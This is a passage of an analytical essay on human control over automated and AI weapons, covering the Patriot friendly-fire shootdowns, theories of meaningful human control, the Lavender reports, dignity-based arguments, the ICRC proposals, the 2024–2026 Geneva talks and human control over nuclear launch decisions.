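A very accurate classifier can produce that result if real targets are rare enough. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30-day campaign, and the board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million such observations and the whole system went wrong in one out of every million, it would fire on two friendly aircraft. If it also fired on nine real missiles, two of its eleven targets would be friendly, even though it had classified friendly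 aircraft correctly 99.9999% of the time. Crews who had seen the system get almost everything right could easily have overlooked how much less they should trust its threat warnings.

The board's main criticism was that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. It recommended more operator oversight and control, better IFF, and more sharing of information between air defence systems. Among other measures, the British inquiry recommended research into the Tornado's IFF failures. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry also wanted crews to test their IFF after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

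The most drastic change came immediately after the second shootdown, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in the campaign. Hawley reports that the Air Force still held this authority in 2017. The Army also added oversight to its firing decisions and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and friendly-fire incidents kept occurring in operational tests.

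More human control may not prevent these mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets over the Red Sea and hit one, forcing its crew to eject. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators concluded that the commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. An officer with the power to decide can be as poorly informed as a Patriot crew, so a good account of control has to cover what people know as well as what they are able to do.

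### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, while criticising the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons. Its premises were that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without clearly understanding the situation, does not really have control. The phrase soon entered the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Its vagueness probably helped, since governments could support it without agreeing on what it required.

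The test of human control appeals to people partly because they worry about a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the decision. Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that if a machine learns new rules during use, nobody may have enough control over it to deserve the blame.

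Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the army that they could not predict everything the weapon would do. The commander ordered its use but did not choose the target, and blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow thought that fighting a just war requires someone we can justly hold responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He considered the obvious reply that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk, but thought it unfair to blame commanders for actions they could not control.

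Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say exactly what control requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control their actions if the process behind them responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions:

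- *Tracking:* The system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts in its environment. This applies however many layers of software and equipment stand between a person and the effects.
- *Tracing:* It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who meets two requirements. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and the effects it may have. They must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

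The "system" here includes the operators and the organisation around them as well as the machine. It could meet the tracking condition without anyone watching a screen, and could fail it even if an operator approves every shot. The tracing condition allows responsibility to rest on a decision made well before the harm. Drunk drivers may be unable to steer properly when they hit someone, but we can trace the crash to their decision to drink before driving.

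### Patriot under the two conditions

In Iraq, Patriot tracked the reason for shooting down missiles much better than the reason for sparing friendly aircraft. The second reason affected its classifications mainly through IFF, which performed so poorly in exercises that the Defense Science Board was puzzled nobody had fixed it. Other relevant facts, such as which anti-radiation missiles Iraq might have and which routes aircraft were taking home, had no effect on the outcome. An alert crew might have supplied those facts, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had training that discouraged doubt and poor communications. So Patriot fails the tracking condition in that case even if we count the crew as part of the system.

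The tracing condition is harder to apply. The crew did not understand that the system might confuse an aircraft with a missile. According to Hawley, operational tests had revealed this problem, but operator training did not cover it. He traces the shootdowns to choices that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, likewise blames a disconnect between Army users and the contractors who wrote Patriot's software. Hawley understood the danger by 1992 but had no power to change how units used the system.

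If tracing requires somebody who actually understood the system and also had authority over it, Patriot seems to fail. But the condition can also be met by someone who was merely *in a position* to understand the system. Officials who could have read the test results were probably in that position, so Patriot may pass. Officials should not escape blame by leaving reports unread, so this is a reasonable way to assign it. But using the same standard to measure control is strange, because the officials' negligence would then help to show that the weapon was under meaningful human control.

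Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, identifies a related weakness in the tracing condition. Applying it tends to mean looking for people who caused an outcome and knew enough about it, but those facts do not settle who ought to answer for it. For example, it is unclear whether designers should answer for a user's action that their product invited but did not force. Kuilman argues that we need explicit norms about who has which duties. For Patriot, such norms could have made one named officer responsible for deciding whether the software's criteria suited Iraq.

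Nobody seems to have been held accountable for the deaths. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command found that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures when they fired. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, which he thought unwarranted, but Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young men responsible.

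Patriot's software did not learn in the field, so this does not look like the gap that Matthias described. People had written its criteria, and other people could have inspected them. Responsibility was spread so thinly across contractors, officials, trainers and crews that each had a plausible excuse. Assigning duties in advance might solve that problem, but banning machines that learn would not.

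### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The defence department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise this judgement. The 2023 version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI's agreement with the department cited it. The directive does not require a human to approve each target. In a paper submitted to the United Nations talks in 2018, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. A commander who decides where and when to switch on an automatic weapon may therefore have exercised enough judgement. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the department should have meaningful human control of its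 AI.

The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. One exemption covers weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select objects, not people, as targets. Phalanx and Patriot fit this description fairly well. The exemption is sensible for a gun that shoots at missiles, but it depends on what the weapon is *meant* to select. Patriot was meant to select missiles in Iraq, but it killed three airmen because it misclassified their aircraft.

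The exemption removes only the extra review. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgement, and the directive calls for realistic testing and adequate training, both of which would have helped in 2003. But "appropriate" is so vague that an outsider has almost nothing to check. Hawley saw the same problem with an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defence, which nobody had clearly defined. He writes that developers and commanders confidently claimed to meet it, even when that meant little more than having "a warm body" at the control station.

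*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode, 2021) describes a study of 28 air defence systems by Bode and Tom Watts. They argue that decades of automating these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control over specific uses of force and set a bad precedent for what counts as such control. If they are right, policymakers should be careful about using existing practice to define "appropriate" human control, because each new system could look acceptable by leaving the operator only slightly less to do than the last.

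### Twenty seconds per target

A human in the loop can have very little control even when no missile is approaching. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers approved its suggestions for bombing with very little checking. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. According to the officers, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If the figures of 37,000 and 10% are right, Lavender wrongly marked roughly 3,700 people.

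The Israeli army denied this, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to check independently whether each target met the legal criteria.

If the officers' account is accurate, the arrangement falls under Article 36's second premise, since a person who checks only a target's sex has no clear awareness of whether the target is a militant. It probably fails the tracking condition too, because evidence that someone was a civilian could rarely have changed the outcome in those 20 seconds. Patriot's crew were short of time because a missile seemed to be on its way, whereas the Lavender officers were rushed by a workload that the army could have reduced. If the army's account is accurate, the same database could have been part of a properly controlled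 process. In both accounts a human approves each target, so both would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval.

### Anthropic's refusal

The US defence department wanted to use the AI company Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use them in fully autonomous weapons. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* calls the resulting dispute with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a "showdown".

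In a public statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He also said that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve reliability. His argument applies the competence test and adds a demand for oversight, so if the models improved enough, the company would need a different argument to keep refusing.

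Part of the dispute was about who should decide when the models were good enough. The department could have agreed with Amodei about their current abilities and still objected to a supplier making that decision. Patriot also shows why reliability has to be judged for a particular setting. It probably stopped all nine ballistic missiles it faced, but it was not reliable enough for an airspace full of friendly jets.

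### One task, two verdicts

Whether a task meets the conditions for human control depends on how and where it is carried out, so those conditions can't identify tasks that should never be delegated. Shooting down whatever the radar classifies as an incoming missile might pass for Safeguard, where almost anything approaching would have been a warhead, but it failed over Iraq. Phalanx might pass on a warship in the open ocean and fail on one anchored near a busy airport. A single Patriot battery could move from failing towards passing within a week if the Army delivered its radios, loaded the missing codes and trained its crew to question what the screen showed.

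Defenders of the control test can reply that it should judge particular arrangements, because armies deploy particular weapons with particular crews, and a bad arrangement can kill people even when the task is acceptable to delegate. A single verdict on all of air defence would either forbid Phalanx, which protects hundreds of sailors from a missile they could not stop themselves, or permit the arrangement that killed the Tornado's crew. The control test also helps to find the fault, since each failed condition points to something the Army could have changed.

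Defenders also warn against asking only whether the operator had meaningful control. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* gives the example of a drone that requests permission to strike a vehicle before it enters a residential area. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six civilians. Somebody had designed or approved a weapon that would fire if the operator did not answer, and that would have been a bad decision even if the operator had reacted faster.

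War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that having a human in the loop sometimes produces worse results, as with ship defences that must respond at superhuman speed, and that apparent control can distract people from better solutions. This is a strong objection to requiring human approval for every shot, which would wrongly forbid Phalanx in automatic mode. It is a weaker objection to tracking and tracing, which allow a machine to fire on its own if it responds to the right reasons and somebody properly answers for it.

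But that flexibility means the two conditions rarely support a permanent ban. Tracing does give a reason in principle, because someone would have to answer for even a flawless weapon, but an army can meet that demand without having a person decide when to fire. Suppose that a future weapon hunts down enemy soldiers and distinguishes them from civilians better than any human could. Its commander understands how it works, knows how often it fails, and accepts responsibility for every death. Many people would still object to a machine deciding whom to kill, but since the weapon could pass both conditions, they would need a reason other than a lack of human control.

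## Weapons that target people and the test of human dignity

A weapon that finds and kills enemy soldiers without error can pass the control test if its commander understands it and is accountable for every death. People who would still ban it usually appeal to human dignity, the idea that every person has a worth that others must respect regardless of what they could gain by ignoring it. The dignity test forbids delegating a task to a machine when doing so treats the person affected as an object. But the laws of war already allow soldiers to kill each other, so supporters of the test have to explain why a soldier whom a rifleman may lawfully shoot is wronged when a machine decides to fire the same bullet.

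### Four accounts of the wrong

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave the best-known explanation in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He asked whether robots may kill anyone at all, including enemy fighters, regardless of whether they would obey the laws of war. He argued that nobody should die by deliberate force unless a human being has deliberated about it and taken on the moral burden of the death, and that a machine cannot do this for us because it has no morality and is not itself mortal. If both claims are true, greater accuracy would not make the killing acceptable. Heyns asked governments to suspend the development of such weapons. In later essays he tied the argument more closely to dignity, saying that these weapons reduce people to data and leave them with nobody whose humanity they can appeal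 to.

The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion from human rights law. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he starts from the right not to lose one's life arbitrarily. He argues that a killing is arbitrary unless someone has judged that the reasons for it are good enough in that particular case, and that only a human can make that judgement. People with the authority to kill therefore have a duty not to delegate that authority to a machine. Heyns's argument is mainly about what the victim can claim, while Asaro's is about what the person in charge may do, so the duty Asaro describes would hold even if every soldier on both sides agreed to face robots.

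Robert Sparrow, whose earlier argument was about responsibility, turned to respect in *Robots and Respect* (2016), building on Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), which holds that even an attack is a relation between persons. A soldier who shoots an attacker could in principle tell him, "I am doing this because of what you are doing to us," but could not say that to the attacker's child. Sparrow argued that killing in war has to preserve this relation, and that it is lost if a robot chooses the target, because nobody on the other side has recognised the victim as a person. He admitted that the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a means by which soldiers kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as the proper treatment of the dead does. Sparrow thought even this weaker argument justified a ban.

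Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser focused on motives in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group and joins the army when his country happens to have a just cause for fighting them. He kills only lawful targets, but most people would be uneasy about sending him. They argue that a decision to kill should be made for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for moral reasons, even if it always picks the targets a good soldier would. They conclude only that its decisions would be deficient in one respect, which other considerations could outweigh, such as a large number of civilian lives saved.

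### Landmines, shells and bombs

Long before computers, people were dying in war without anyone deliberating about them. In the First World War, gunners shelled map squares for days without seeing who was there. A bomber crew that attacks a barracks at night does not know who is asleep inside. A soldier who buries a landmine may be in another country, or dead, by the time somebody steps on it.

These cases create a dilemma for Heyns. If a human must deliberate about each victim, his principle forbids most artillery and bombing, a ban hardly any government would accept. If a human only has to deliberate about the attack as a whole, then a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a valley for an hour to destroy the infantry there may have deliberated as carefully as any gunner.

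A defender of the dignity test can look for a middle position. A gunner doesn't know his victims' names, but he decides that a particular place will come under fire now, and he can stop if an observer reports a white flag. Once a commander has released an autonomous weapon, who dies depends on what its sensors detect after her decision. This real difference separates autonomous weapons from shells and bombs, but it groups them with landmines, which are also set off later by victims nobody has chosen.

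Many supporters of a ban would be happy with that, since most countries have joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. But the main argument for that treaty was that mines maim civilians, often decades after a war. This argument would not apply to a mine that could reliably distinguish soldiers from farmers and disarmed itself when the war ended. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that its members object to death without deliberation.

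Asaro wants a human to judge the legitimacy of force in each case, but it is unclear how many attacks one judgement can cover. A barrage of a thousand shells can count as one case or a thousand. A commander might authorise a weapon to make three attacks in the next hour, or three hundred in the next month. The second looks much more like giving up the decision, but the principle does not define the point between the two at which a commander stops judging cases and starts delegating them.

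The same comparison requires Sparrow, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, to say whether the robot is a killer or a tool. Nobody complains that an artillery shell kills for the wrong reasons. If an autonomous weapon is also a tool, the commander does the killing, and her reasons may be excellent. If the weapon is the killer, the complaint about its reasons stands, but then we have to treat the weapon as an agent even though it supposedly cannot act for reasons.

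One reply is that delegating a decision can leave it without a reason even if the thing that settles it is not an agent. If an officer tosses a coin to decide whether to shell a farmhouse, the coin is not an agent, but nobody has chosen the farmhouse for a reason. This argument works well for a coin but less well for a weapon that attacks what its commander, for good reasons, told it to look for.

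### Birnbacher and Sharkey

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that dignity belongs in this debate. In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), he argues that people have stretched the concept until it covers almost anything they find morally repugnant. In its stricter sense, dignity protects individuals from treatment such as torture and humiliation. Birnbacher sees no clear reason why death from an autonomous weapon should violate it more than the same death from a piloted bomber. The Geneva Conventions give his narrow reading some support. They forbid "outrages upon personal dignity", but the ban protects people taking no active part in the fighting, such as prisoners and the wounded.

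The usual reply is that an act can violate a person's dignity without affecting how they feel. Mutilating a corpse, for example, is degrading although the dead person feels nothing. So Birnbacher cannot settle the question by comparing victims' experiences. But his opponents still need one of the four arguments to show that autonomous weapons are degrading.

Supporters of the dignity test can also point out that a human enemy might show mercy. In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves described seeing a German soldier through his telescopic sight, taking a bath about 700 yards away. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. The bather had a chance that a typical autonomous weapon would not have given him, because either man could refuse to shoot, and Graves did. It is less clear that he died with more dignity because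 the sergeant was willing. An army could also program a robot never to fire at bathers, which would have saved him. Heyns might answer that obeying such a rule is not mercy, but the difference might not matter to the bather.

Human involvement can also be too cursory to respect the people targeted. If the anonymous officers are right about how the Israeli army used Lavender, their hurried approvals met a requirement for a human decision but involved hardly any of what Heyns meant by deliberation.

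Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, takes a more sympathetic view in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019). She accepts that these weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but notes that other weapons and technologies do too. Because the concept is also ambiguous, she advises campaigners to combine arguments from dignity with other objections, including the risk that the weapons will break the laws of war or make wars more likely.

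A supporter of the dignity test can reply that a common wrong is still wrong, and that perhaps artillery should trouble us more than it does. This position is consistent, but it makes the test more over-inclusive. Anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons but allow artillery needs a narrower rule.

### The Red Cross rule

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed such a rule in May 2021. It asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand and predict. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area, away from civilians, and with a human able to supervise them and switch them off.

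The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban also covers weapons whose target profile, the description that their sensors try to match, otherwise represents a person. It would forbid anti-personnel mines and robots that hunt infantry, but would not cover shells or bombs, since a person aims them. This way of identifying weapons that target people is the most useful part of the proposal, because an inspector could apply it by looking at what sets the weapon off, without a theory of dignity.

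Suppose an army has a predictable autonomous weapon that searches a stretch of desert for one hour.

- **A crewed tank.** The weapon's profile describes a tank, which is military by nature, so the weapon may attack it within the agreed limits. It will probably kill the soldiers inside. If one of them climbs out and runs, the weapon must not go after him.
- **An empty vehicle.** The weapon may also destroy an empty tank. But it may not attack an empty bus, even if the bus carried troops that morning. A bus is a military target only while soldiers use it, and the ICRC gives the example of one that has gone back to purely civilian use before the strike.
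- **A soldier on foot.** The weapon may not attack him, even if he is armed, alone and certainly an enemy. Programming it to look for rifles held at shoulder height would not help, because that profile still represents a person.

The rule's results do not match the dignity arguments very well. Soldiers in a tank can die without any human deliberating about them, while nobody's dignity is at stake in an empty bus. "Destroying a tank" and "killing its crew" describe the same event, and Heyns would presumably care about the second description, even if one could say that the weapon attacks a machine and never sorts people into those who live and those who die. The rule works because it fixes one level of description in advance, the target profile.

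The ICRC has reasons other than dignity for its proposed ban. Its 2021 position relied partly on ethics, but the 2026 paper gives three practical arguments. First, it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Second, police forces might start using such weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Third, criminals, terrorists or abusive governments might acquire them.

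Only the argument about combat clearly depends on how well the machine performs, since a flawless weapon would recognise a surrender. Better technology would not prevent misuse, and might make the weapons more attractive to a government that wanted to kill its opponents. The ban can therefore be justified even for flawless weapons, and even if Birnbacher is right about dignity. But the worry about misuse applies to rifles too, so it supports the ban only if autonomous weapons would make abuse considerably easier.

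### From the December draft to the September report

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons thought to be indiscriminate or excessively harmful. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) held 30 days of formal meetings to draft elements of a possible agreement. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block any phrase.

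The 18 December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. States disagreed over the word "identify." According to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025), the United States argued for it because it excludes simple contact mines, which explode when touched, without identifying anything, and which other rules already cover. Austria wanted to leave the word out, warning that with it, only one of the chair's five examples of loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, would still count as autonomous.

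The report that the group adopted in September 2026 has a more elaborate definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record shortly before the adoption that he understood the definition to depend on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to qualify even when its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode. He also distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group that the people planning the attack have chosen. If an officer sees eight tanks on a road and sends a weapon against those eight, the weapon apparently falls outside the definition. If she tells it to attack any tanks it finds within ten kilometres, it falls inside. This is close to the position Heyns's defenders need to exempt artillery, because it depends on whether a human picked out the victims,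 at least as a group.

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September this had become "control and human judgement", which separates "human" from "control". United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the delegations' debate over the change. Israel said the old phrase suggested that a human must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military needs, and that the essential thing is for humans to make the judgements the law requires. Canada and Greece preferred the original but would accept the change, Greece because the text still made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to attach "human" to both words.

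With the new order, a government could more easily claim that a timer and a boundary in the software supply the control, and that a commander supplied the judgement the day before. But the old phrase did not clearly exclude this either. In the 2025 consultation that Varella describes, Australia, Brazil, France and Germany all said that compliance with the law does not always require direct control. The ICRC agreed, as long as people control the weapon's effects. Singapore later cited air defence as a case where a human could not meaningfully intervene throughout an engagement. Human Rights Watch had a good answer for less urgent cases. The law forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage, and someone who set the weapon's parameters long before may not know either the harm or the advantage at the moment of the attack.

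Other changes affected the dignity argument more directly. Under the December draft, states were to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" when operating these weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, the September report omits that reference and those to design and development, and it replaces international law in general with international humanitarian law, the part that governs conduct in war. These changes make it harder to use the text against a weapon that complies with the laws of war but treats people in ways many find degrading. Asaro's argument begins with human rights law, which protects a broader set of interests than the laws of war do.

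The references to predictability and explainability were in the text for less time. They were not in the December draft, and Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers complained that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The ICRC's paper shows that the July 2026 draft required these three qualities and explainability. Human Rights Watch says the final version removes all four.

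Presenting the report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch said that its safety measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is less demanding than explainability. If a weapon hits the right vehicle in 980 of 1,000 realistic trials, its users may have a fair idea of its effects even if no one can explain the 20 mistakes. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the battlefield resembles the trials, as Patriot crews in Iraq found.

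By July, the draft contained neither of the ICRC's two limits on targets. The December draft would have restricted the weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC treats as a version of its own limit to things that are military by nature, but that restriction had been removed. The July draft also did not ban targeting people. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said in Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours. Austria joined the consensus but also complained about fundamental changes that a few delegations had made at the last minute.

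### Reasons for and against binding rules

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. Both prefer national guidelines to a treaty, but they have argued for this in different ways.

Varella reports that the United States objected mainly to the concept of human control. American delegates said that neither a treaty nor customary law requires it, that governments understand it differently, and that a single vague standard would let each state apply it as it liked. They accepted human control as one way to obey the law, but wanted the group to set out the existing legal rules and list specific measures for following them. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed that human control is not a separate legal requirement, although both supported the phrase.

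Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. Russia accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. Türkiye likewise joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, and said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding agreement.

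Supporters of a treaty want it partly because existing law was written for human fighters. Austria argued that new technology can require new concepts, and that governments had already gone beyond existing law when they banned cluster munitions. It also wanted common legal standards to replace many national interpretations. Panama raised the responsibility gap again, saying that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible when a weapon's use violates the law. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants binding rules before the technology advances too far. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that he has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, which is very close to the ICRC's position.

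The American complaint about vagueness has some force, because armies have understood phrases such as "positive human control" very differently. But it is an argument for precise rules, and the ICRC's ban on targeting people is fairly precise. The Pentagon's own directive makes a similar distinction, exempting some defensive weapons from senior review only if they select objects and not people. Russia's claim that the weapons could reduce harm is a competence argument. If true, it should matter a lot to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who treat the wrong as one consideration among several, but it would not persuade Heyns, who had already assumed that the robots might save lives.

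### The Review Conference

The treaty's members met again in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations. Stop Killer Robots had counted 70 of the treaty's 128 members in favour, according to Human Rights Watch. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, according to Anews. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so majority support was not enough to start negotiations.

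The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". The expert group will write the instrument and recommend its legal status, so it could still become a binding protocol.

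Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the members have moved from discussing elements of an instrument to writing one, but any state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

The president expects the next two years to clarify which weapons governments can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. The ICRC proposed the same two-part structure in 2021. After the conference, it repeated that the prohibition should cover weapons that directly target people.

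## Nuclear launch and the test of irreversible harm

Most nuclear-armed states now agree that a human must decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, although governments have argued for over a decade about whether a machine may choose to kill a soldier. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. The irreversible-harm test applies the same reasoning to other tasks.

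### What governments have promised

In August 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the US repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October and extended it to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. The Trump administration kept the policy, saying in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing such decisions.

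Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower agreement in November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) mentions human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", not over the information behind it. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that the Chinese summary of Xi's September 2026 meeting with Donald Trump affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". This is broader than the 2024 statement but vaguer.

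Congress has legislated on only part of this. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

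Pakistan has also endorsed human control. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, October 2025) listed four nuclear-armed states without a clear official position: Russia, India, Israel and North Korea. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would stay under human control, and Russia told that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role. Only Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea now appear to lack a clear position. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system, though this may refer to standing orders rather than a machine.

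### Actions that nobody can undo

The precise test forbids delegating an action that would do vast harm that nobody can undo. It applies to actions rather than to every decision that could cause a catastrophe if made wrongly. A test that covered all such decisions would forbid the safety system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when instruments detect danger, since a wrong decision about whether to shut down could be catastrophic. The shutdown itself does little harm, and the operators can restart the reactor later, so the precise test allows a machine to stop something dangerous, though not to start it.

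By the same reasoning, a machine could block a nuclear launch but never order one. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggests that governments discuss similar automated "firebreaks" to prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. The American commitment is stricter in this respect because it keeps a human in the loop for both starting and ending nuclear use.

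Irreversibility matters because people usually improve machines by correcting their mistakes. A bank can adjust its fraud filter after customers complain, but a launch program's first mistake could start a nuclear war, which no later correction could undo. This reason is contingent because it depends on how reliable the program is, but we have no good way of showing that a launch program is reliable enough. If a system handles *n* independent cases without an error, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a launch program would misjudge fewer than one warning in 10,000, we would need to test it on about 30,000 realistic warnings without a mistake. Su and colleagues report a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises even to train such systems. Simulations could supply enough warnings, but nobody knows how closely they would resemble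 a real attack.

Some people would add that only an accountable leader may take a nation into nuclear war. This is a reason in principle not to delegate the decision, but it does not depend on irreversibility, because it would apply equally to a war that did little lasting damage.

### Petrov and the five missiles

The standard evidence for a human check is a false alarm on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in a bunker near Moscow monitoring Oko, a satellite system for detecting the flames of American missiles. Shortly after midnight, Oko reported one launch and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a malfunction. He later said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radar.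 The usual explanation is that the system registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

The incident shows that a warning system can be badly wrong and a person can catch the mistake using knowledge the system lacks. Oko could detect what looked like flames, but it had no information about how the United States was likely to start a war.

Petrov may not have prevented a war on his own. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted a warning of five missiles. We also can't tell from one case how often officers catch false warnings. Petrov himself thought that colleagues with a more conventional military background would have reported an attack.

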